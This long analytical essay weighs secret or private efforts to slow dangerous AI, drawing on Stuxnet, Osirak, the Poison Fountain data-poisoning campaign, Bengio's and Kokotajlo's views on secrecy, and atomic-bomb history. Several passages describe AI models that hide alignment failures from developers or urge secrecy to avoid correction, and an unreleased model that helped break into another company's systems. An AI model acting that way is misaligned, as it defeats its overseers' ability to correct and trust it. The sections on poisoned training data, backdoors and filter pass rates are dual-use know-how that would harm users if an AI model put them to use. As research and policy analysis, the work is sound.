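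So the strike may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. A defender of the strike could reasonably answer that Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway, and that without the strike it would have had a working reactor to learn from. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief supports this reply, explaining that Iraq wanted Osirak to learn how to run a reactor better suited to producing plutonium. But the Gulf War interrupted the secret programme, and the planners of the 1981 strike could not have counted on that.

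The brief also suggests that an attack is more likely to help when a state has barely started. Such a state may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology rebuilds faster, and its officials and scientists have invested too much to stop. Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis, since so few cases exist. If it holds for AI, the leading developers, whom a worried group would most want to stop, are the worst targets for a disabling tool because they know how to replace whatever they lose.

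Going underground would be especially damaging with AI, because a developer that scatters and hides its computing power after an attack makes a later agreement harder to verify. Outsiders may also relax in the false belief that the problem is gone, a risk the brief warns of.

### Did Stuxnet slow Iran down?

Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberweapon, damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so Iran lost more than a tenth of them.

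How long the code delayed Iran is disputed. The journalist David Sanger said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2012) that the official internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts told him the Iranians had recovered fairly quickly. He added that nobody will ever know what Iran would have built without the attack. The official estimate came from the governments that ran the operation, which had an interest in its success.

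A later report from the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and his co-authors worked, took a middle position. In the passages quoted by the Iran Times, the institute concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. It added that the loss of centrifuges might matter more than it seemed, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type in total.

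Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, was more sceptical. She called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, likewise suggests that the cyberattacks spurred Iran to produce more. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

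A stockpile that grows almost tenfold in five years doubles about every 18 months. If Iran's enrichment capacity grew at a similar pace, losing 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges would have delayed its program by about three months, by the formula above. Broken machines alone don't explain a delay of 18 months, but the official estimate could still be right if the attack also confused Iran's engineers and made them expand more cautiously.

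Even the two governments behind Stuxnet could not contain it. According to Sanger, the code escaped from Natanz, and President Obama let the operation continue after officials assured him that it would not damage computers elsewhere. A private group that lost control of a similar tool would have nobody to ask for such an assurance, and would probably have much less expertise to judge the risk itself.

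### Poison Fountain

One private group is already trying to damage AI systems. Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, supplies corrupted text and code that website owners can feed to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training. The people behind it are anonymous. Futurism reported that they work for major American AI companies, but this claim comes from a single insider who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. Poison Fountain is designed as a disabling tool, like the tool in case C, but it is much more public.

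On its website, the group says it agrees with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider doesn't think regulation can solve the problem, because the technology has already spread around the world. "What's left is weapons," the insider told The Register. But this reasoning also counts against the weapon, because corrupted training data can at most affect future models, not the ones that have already spread.

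The group's supporters want to serve a terabyte of corrupted data a day by the end of 2026. The little evidence on uptake suggests that the project is small. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. In the crawls from January to June 2026 they found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own site. They also checked one website that had independently deployed the tool, and the archive held no record of it. On the project's Reddit forum, the developer had written more than half of the posts whose author was known. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may have picked up far more than 14 documents.

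Zhang and colleagues also examined whether the material would do harm once a company had collected it. They read 322 documents and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. A public system for filtering code let through 93.6% of the project's code, almost the same as for real code. Text filters let through between 0.1% and 50.8% of the project's text. Ordinary quality filters may therefore not reliably catch the errors, but the companies' own filters are private and could be better. The researchers didn't train a model on the material, so their results don't show whether it would make a model worse.

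People who think data poisoning can work often cite an experiment by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that as few as 250 documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular phrase, in each of four models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not need more. The result is important for security, but a backdoor changes a model's behavior only when the chosen phrase appears. Poison Fountain would have to make models worse in general, and its assorted errors don't reinforce one another as 250 documents teaching the same response do.

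There is no evidence so far that Poison Fountain has slowed any developer. METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated during the same year, so any effect there must have been small compared with whatever was speeding the company up. In a forum discussion of *Poison Fountain*, one supporter argued that making AI worse for a while gives people that much more time for "a real action". Others replied that recent gains don't depend on freshly scraped data. A developer that notices a problem can also return to older, clean data or an earlier version of its model, which limits the delay to the length of the failed training run.

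The strongest complaint about data poisoning is that it could harm ordinary users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on AI systems with narrower training data and fewer security checks than the big commercial models. If so, the developers with the most dangerous systems are the best protected from poisoning, and the damage falls on patients and bank customers. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) adds that people tend to trust AI too much, so they may act on the wrong answers instead of giving up on the product.

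A separate Reddit group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). For a while, people who asked the search engine whether the president was dead got a false answer, but no AI project was delayed. The summary appears to have since been corrected. A media researcher quoted in the article expects AI companies to tolerate some poisoning because human-written posts are so valuable to them.

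Corrupted code could also undermine the other countermeasures. If it did make models write more faulty software, a dangerous AI system would have more flaws to exploit, and the engineers working on hardening would have more to repair.

### Would stopping every rival be enough?

Writers in online forums have argued that even a pivotal act that stopped all other AI projects at once, so that no rival could carry on, might not gain much time.

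One of them describes a hypothetical limited AI that completely and permanently shuts down every competing project. Its makers no longer have to race anyone, but they face what the writer calls internal time pressure. They must soon launch a far more powerful AI that will shape the whole human future, and they have very little time to decide what it should aim for.

The writer makes the example as favourable as possible. The United Nations Security Council has authorised the limited AI, the world's voters will choose the goal of its successor, and the engineers can build whatever the voters choose. All the goals on offer are good except one, which has a flaw that nobody has noticed. An AI with that goal would gently persuade people, over a few dozen generations, to let humanity die out. Everyone would live well and nobody would object. If this goal wins the vote before somebody finds the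 flaw, humanity will still die out, even though the pivotal act prevented an earlier extinction. The writer concludes that people should study now which goals to give a powerful AI, instead of counting on having time later.

The example assumes the internal pressure, so a sceptic can fairly ask why the makers couldn't simply wait. Some plausible reasons are that governments might try to seize the limited AI, the group might split, or its members might lose confidence that they could control it for much longer. But a group that planned for these dangers might still get decades, so the argument shows only that time after a pivotal act is not guaranteed.

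One commenter cited an example from Arbital in which an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have more than 800 years to think in one month. Arbital counts this as pivotal because it greatly improves the odds, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. A delay is therefore better measured by how much useful work people can do in it than by calendar months. Another commenter added that nobody may be able to tell beforehand whether an act will be pivotal. That uncertainty makes it harder for a group to justify a drastic step on the grounds that it will gain time.

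Another writer asks what would happen after someone burned all the GPUs. People would still know how to make chips and would start building new ones, so the formula is clearly wrong to give an infinite delay when *f* is zero. Whoever burned the GPUs would have to keep people from rebuilding them for as long as AI remained dangerous. The writer thinks that people who had never been told the reason for such a ban would rise up against it, so a lasting delay would require suppressing humanity permanently.

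As an alternative, the writer proposes that an aligned superintelligent AI demonstrate its power without harming anyone, explain the danger, and then switch itself off. Humanity could then decide for itself whether to regulate AI and the hardware it runs on. This avoids permanent coercion, but the demonstration would not by itself stop anyone. It might lead to a long and legitimate pause if governments responded quickly. Otherwise, every other developer would have learned that superintelligence is possible and have a new reason to hurry.

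## Does secrecy help or hurt such a project?

The simplest reason for secrecy is that an attacker who knows how a defence works can practise against it. Someone with a copy of a spam filter can rewrite a message until it gets through, and a hostile AI could do the same with a published method for detecting hostile AI.

### Bengio's confidential labs

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, which resembles case B, the secretly trained defensive AI, starts from this reason. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he expects regulation to come late and leave gaps, so he also wants research on countermeasures against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a human intended those goals. He thinks people will need the help of a smarter-than-human AI against a smarter-than-human enemy.

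Publishing defensive AI research would let criminals, or a rogue AI that can read the whole internet, design attacks that get round the defences. Publication could also spread advances in AI capabilities. Bengio expects rogue AIs to come mostly from the latest published research, so defenders who keep their own discoveries private could stay ahead of them.

That expectation looks weaker in 2026, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models and have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. The OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face's systems was one of these. To stay ahead of such a system, the defenders would have to outdo the companies' secret work as well as all published research, and a nonprofit would probably start well behind.

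Bengio proposes safeguards to accompany the secrecy. Several independent nonprofit labs, in several democracies, would do the research and share it with one another. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the labs. An umbrella organisation answering to many countries would set the safety standards, and the rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one lab lost control of its AI, or one of the democracies collapsed, the other labs could respond with systems of similar strength.

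He rules out companies because investors would push them towards market share. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He is nearly as wary of governments, which might want to use the technology against other countries or their own political opponents, so he wants them to negotiate the funding together.

Bengio would hide the methods from the public and from attackers, but many governments would know about the labs and help deploy what they built. A single company or nonprofit that secretly trains a defensive AI would have the confidentiality he proposes without the safeguards meant to make it tolerable. It would also lack a second lab to correct its mistakes, and Bengio says nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe.

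A network of labs protects well against one lab going wrong but poorly against spies, because each added lab makes a leak more likely. If each of five labs has a 10% chance of leaking in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Because the labs share their results, one leak could expose the work of all five.

Bengio's concerns have stayed much the same since then. In the summary of his essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He wants the world to manage transformative AI as a global public good. The summary doesn't mention confidential defensive labs, so it is unclear whether he still supports the details of the 2023 plan.

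### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks secrecy would make the most powerful AI projects much more dangerous. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is about companies racing to AGI, but its argument also applies to case B if the defensive system is strong enough.

When he wrote, he guessed that leading companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will stretch this gap while they use the system to automate their research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and perhaps a shutdown. As a result, he expects that only a few dozen people will have the job of working out whether the latest AIs are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials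 will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

Those decisions could be very hard. Suppose the system behaves well but might be pretending. Someone proposes a redesign that would let the developers monitor its thoughts. It would take months of work and a lot of money, it would make the system weaker, and nobody is sure that it would work. A large community of scientists might at least find out.

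Kokotajlo predicts that the project will most likely end up with broadly superhuman systems that are misaligned but that the people in charge believe are aligned. He distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which developers can notice and fix, from failures that lead the system to stop them from noticing. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single failure of the second kind can be catastrophic, and he expects several in a hurried project. He also gives rough odds for the different outcomes, but he uses seven labels for a list of six and the odds add up to 95%, so his verbal prediction deserves more weight than the numbers.

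If the AI turns out to be aligned, the same few people have unprecedented power and could tell it to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation, in which the leaders fear going on trial for their earlier reckless decisions and ask their AIs how to avoid that.

He expects the leaders to tell the White House, though not necessarily for good reasons. A president who hears about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who has already agreed to keep the secret will see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a serious problem for any group that plans to make up for its secrecy by briefing one powerful official, because the official may end up helping to protect the project from scrutiny.

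Foreign governments may discover a project that is hidden from the public. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out what American AGI projects are doing, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is weaker for a small group that no spy agency has heard of, but such a group would have much less protection than the Manhattan Project if an agency did take an interest.

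### Why he changed his mind, and what he proposes

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity because he expected it to set off an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or using AI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, so secrecy prevents much less racing than he thought. He had also hoped good people would get to AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power.

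Kokotajlo says he had thought about openness too simplistically, as a choice between total secrecy and giving everyone the model. Under his middle way, companies would keep the weights away from terrorists but tell the public what their latest systems can do. They would publish a safety case (a reasoned argument that the system will not endanger the public) and let their employees criticise it without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety questions, although the same small group would still make the final decisions.

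The middle way conflicts with Bengio's reason for confidentiality when the system is a defensive AI. The researchers would not see the weights, but they would see how the system behaves, which is what an attacker needs in order to practise against it. Among ten thousand people, some will talk. A project could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders test whether the system is honest and stays under control, while hiding the particular signs it uses to recognise an attack. An attacker gains little from learning, for example, that the system obeys a shutdown order.

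This works less well for the other two cases. In case A, a group with a list of unrepaired software flaws has a good reason to hide the list until the repairs are out, but not to hide that it is looking for flaws. Secrecy is most useful in case C, the hardest project to justify to others, because publishing how the tool works would let the rival prepare and so destroy most of the tool's value.

### Objections to Kokotajlo

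In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, the most thorough critic argued that openness would not spread power. Whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI has the power, and if the developers tell the president truthfully what they have, the president will take it from them. Even developers who honestly wanted to ask all of humanity could not reliably do so, because nobody has a workable method for combining the preferences of billions of people. The critic expected a public process either to fall under government control or to produce a nearly random result.

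I think this objection shows that openness is not enough, but openness can still help. People can more easily sue a project, strike over it, vote against it or refuse to sell it chips if they know it exists.

Another commenter worried about American competitors, which probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published capability scores and employees' comments would point rivals towards the right research, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the leader's answers. Someone replied that people in the industry and investors mostly know what is happening anyway, while the public can dismiss it as hype as long as nobody credible confirms it. Another question was whether a company with a larger lead would use it to improve safety.

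A commenter in the same discussion raised the possibility that information should flow from reckless companies to careful ones but not back. A transparency rule might send it the other way, from careful companies to reckless ones, if the careful companies now guard their secrets best. The commenter didn't consider this a strong objection, and put the chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse at between 2% and 20%.

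One commenter makes a stronger case against secrecy than Kokotajlo does. A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid correction would prefer that few people study it, so it might encourage its developers to keep the project secret and help them find excuses to break earlier promises of openness. The developers in case B should therefore be suspicious if their system advises secrecy.

### How rivals respond to what they suspect

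A security dilemma arises when one side's efforts to defend itself make the other side less safe and provoke a response, even if neither side is aggressive. A country that builds a missile shield may only want to survive an attack, but the shield would also let it attack without fear of retaliation, so its neighbour builds more missiles.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that the security dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference in case B, because an AI that can recognise and repel the best cyberattacks probably knows how to carry them out. Repairing software, as in case A, is much easier to recognise as defensive once the repairs are public. A disabling tool is plainly offensive, whatever its owners intend.

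Rivals respond to what they suspect, which may be worse than the truth. Critch's warning that rivals race harder when they learn of a plan to use force applies to rumours of a plan too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability *p* that a hidden project is a bid for dominance. If it is, and nobody stops it, the rival loses *L*. Sabotaging the project costs the rival *c*, including the risk of retaliation. If the sabotage is sure to work, the rival gains on average by attacking when

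*p* > *c*/*L*

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 10, the rival attacks once it is more than 10% sure. These numbers suit a state-backed project. A private group cannot retaliate as a state can, so *c* might be only 2, and the rival would then attack once it is more than 2% sure.

In this calculation, secrecy makes discovery less likely but raises *p* if the project is discovered, because people tend to assume that a secretive group has something to hide. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of discovering a secret private project, and would then be 50% sure that it was hostile. The chance of sabotage is 30%. An open project that reduced the rival's suspicion to 1% would face no attack, but one that reduced it only to 5% would face certain attack. So a group does better in the open if it can prove it is harmless, but otherwise it has a reason to hide, however uncomfortable that is.

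### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can live with this kind of suspicion if the threats are clear enough. On their account, a state fears a rival's rush to superintelligence because the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Both outcomes are dangerous to the state, so it threatens to sabotage the project.

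The paper gives two precedents for the temptation to strike early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To keep sabotage from turning into war, the paper recommends that states tell each other clearly which steps would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside them.

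All three recommendations require openness between enemies. A threat deters only people who know about it, so the covert tool in case C deters nobody while it remains secret. If the group announces the tool, the group loses the advantage of surprise and the police will know whom to look for. The group also has no embassy or military hotline to explain what would make it attack and what would make it stop.

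The paper separates tame problems, which engineers can solve, from wicked ones, which need constant judgement. It classes preparing cyberattacks on data centres as tame, and setting thresholds for escalation, signalling intent and watching rival projects as wicked. A talented private group might manage the tame part, but if it sabotaged a project without handling the wicked part, the victim would have to interpret the attack by itself.

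A private defensive AI could also become a target. A state willing to sabotage other states' superintelligence projects has no obvious reason to spare a nonprofit's, especially if it learns that the nonprofit has been hiding a system meant to be stronger than all others.

### Leaky projects and sealed ones

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the same danger from the point of view of a government considering a race. It starts from two assumptions shared by people who favour racing, that artificial superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. It argues that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea. If superintelligence could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country's leaders would have good reason to attack a rival's data centres before the system was finished, perhaps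 with a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

A state could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but that contradicts the assumptions. It could also do so if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, but then the state's own victory would be far from assured. The only other way is to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the scale required.

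Spying makes the problem worse and leads to what has been called the transparency-security trade-off. If a project leaks, rivals can copy its work and catch up. If security is so tight that rivals can neither copy the work nor see what it is for, they have more reason to attack.

A private group is in a weaker position than a state on both sides of this trade-off, because it is easier to steal from and easier to attack. It may be easier to hide, but only if it is small. Training a defensive AI to outmatch the world's best systems takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, both of which attract attention. The builders of a covert disabling tool might need neither, so Katzke and Futerman's argument about scale doesn't rule out case C.

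Their argument applies only to a system that rivals believe could bring military dominance, and a tool for repairing software is not one. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which looks doubtful now that companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to develop their most advanced models.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that nobody race and races only if it expects the other to. They reject the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The following illustrative payoffs to one state describe a trust dilemma.

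| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 1 |

If the state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the state would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

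In the trust dilemma, a small change in confidence can determine whether a country races. Suppose Beijing is 60% sure that the United States is holding back, and then discovers a secret AI project at an American nonprofit. Beijing cannot be certain that Washington knew nothing about it. If its confidence falls to 40%, it races, and the private project has caused the race it was meant to prevent. This danger is part of *a*, the risk that the project adds by provoking others.

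### Signalling restraint

A group that fears this response can try to show that it is holding back. A promise alone is weak evidence, since a group that wanted to dominate would make the same promise. A signal is more convincing if a hostile group would have to sacrifice something to send it, or could not send it at all.

One such signal is to give up the dangerous ability. A group that builds a system to detect attacks could leave out any means of striking back and let outsiders confirm this. It could also limit its computing power to a level that inspectors can check, or invite experts from a rival country to examine the project. Bengio's ban on military and economic dominance is more credible if several countries oversee the labs, because each has a reason to report the others. Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, with reporting requirements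 that would make it hard to hide a broken promise.

Most of these signals are incompatible with deep secrecy. A hidden group can at best prepare evidence to present once someone discovers the group. For example, it could publish cryptographic hashes of its dated records, as Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws, and reveal the records later. But the hashes would not prove that the records were complete, and a suspicious government would reasonably ask what the group had left out.

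### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government kept an important discovery about cryptography partly secret for months. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank transactions, private messages and most other internet traffic.

Some of the work was public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. The companies treated findings that did affect systems in use very differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading labs had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked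 it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Whether the government then asked for a pause is disputed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked the two companies to stop this research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, and says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed these accounts.

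The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes that notice as describing a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information.

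The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but many people could not tell how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity stocks soared and even experts struggled to judge the threat. Unrelated research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, added to the confusion. An official eventually said that people didn't have to hoard food.

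On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained a little more in a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing cryptography under stress makes it stronger.

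The purpose of this secrecy was to keep the method from criminals and foreign governments, who might have used it to attack systems that would take years to replace. It also helped that a remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already existed. Banks and companies can move to it without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind, whereas a programmer usually has to know about a software flaw to repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

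But the delay also had drawbacks. The NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Each month that organisations didn't know they should hurry, they sent more data that someone may later read, and they lost time to prepare. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a rushed upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing date errors in computers around the world before the year 2000. A rushed upgrade costs more and can take important systems down.

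Partial disclosure also gave away part of the secret. Soghoian describes how one respected engineer inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a widely used family of codes. Foreign intelligence agencies can read the same guidance. The independent experts who could have corrected bad guesses stayed silent. Soghoian believes they did so because they had promised secrecy and would lose access to the findings if they spoke.

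The episode supports limited secrecy for a private defensive project. The companies hid a method that would have helped attackers, but they told a government early and admitted within months that the problem existed. They didn't need to hide who they were or what they were working on. Such secrets may not last, though, since two companies found weaknesses separately. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones, but a rival lab using similar models could plausibly find them too.

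Telling one government did not settle who should decide. The NSA can use weaknesses to spy, so it has its own reasons to keep them secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. He also argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. If a group confides in a single agency, that agency may want the secret kept longer than public safety requires.

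VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, a private group that sees no official action may wrongly conclude that there is none. It might then secretly build a countermeasure to a project that officials are already secretly restraining, and neither side could warn the other.

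## What do the atomic bomb and secret biodefence programmes show?

People can also fear a secret project that doesn't exist. The physicists who urged the American government to build an atomic bomb thought they were racing Germany, but Germany never started a bomb programme.

Writers on AI often return to this story. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) looks at how well secrecy and spying worked. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) compares the bomb with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s and briefly discusses Soviet biological weapons. Three cases come from outside these works: the American biodefence projects exposed in 2001, the anthrax letters of the same year, and Alfred Loomis's private radar laboratory. The first two show what can happen when secret work is meant to be defensive, and the third is a private initiative that went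 well.

### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had just fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. In early 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium. He feared a German bomb and, though he had no job or official position, began asking physicists in the democracies to stop publishing on the subject.

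Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming that it would work. People who disagree about the danger of AI often mean different things by caution too.

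By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted the majority view of his colleagues, and the group asked a journal to hold back its papers. Szilard's plan would protect scientists' claims to their discoveries. Journals would receive papers as usual but delay printing them, while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and so did a competing group in Washington.

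Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science, and they needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr. An American press report had also convinced them that the news was already out, but the report was about a different, harmless effect. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that reached a journal before all the Americans had joined the pact.

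The French team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold results. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded others to do the same. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee screen papers on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. The government took no part beyond an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

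### Did the silence slow Germany down?

Fermi and a student found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted to keep this result secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed not to publish it. German scientists concluded from their own measurements that graphite would not work, so they chose heavy water and came to depend on the Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged. Weart thought publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

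Later research makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found that scientists on both sides used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons. German graphite was also less pure. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, it came from coal and contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, so abandoning graphite was a rational decision. Ord adds that Soviet scientists published accurate results on graphite in 1940 and that the Germans apparently didn't notice. The Germans could still have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth making, but to benefit they would have had to read it, believe it and find a way to make the material.

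Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that in effect described how to make plutonium for a bomb. But in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published a discovery that gave German scientists the essential clue, although the Germans then did almost nothing with it.

*New report* (2015), from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for MIRI. The study concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events could have gone, but may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

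Szilard's campaign is a good precedent for keeping one's own dangerous results confidential, as the group in case A does with unrepaired software flaws. It is a poor precedent for a covert disabling tool, because Szilard openly asked other physicists to join him, and those who refused remained free to publish.

### A race with one runner

In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible. The scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had good reasons to fear Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany had begun official research early.

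*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses the costs and timetable of the American project to assess whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb. Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had started a determined programme by about mid-1940, but it didn't. German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, so they gave their government no basis for a decision. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

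Some of the evidence about Germany's progress was in its scientific journals, which published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb programme would have needed. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. The Americans probably never did this systematically. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but warned that it could be a deception. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such clues as proof.

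Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because America might not have paid for such an effort in peacetime, though this is speculative. Commenters objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, and that it would have been terrible for a murderous regime to have the only atomic bombs. Ord also thinks the race was reasonable. Belfield largely agrees that starting it was reasonable, but puts more weight on the value of better information and on what the scientists did once they had it.

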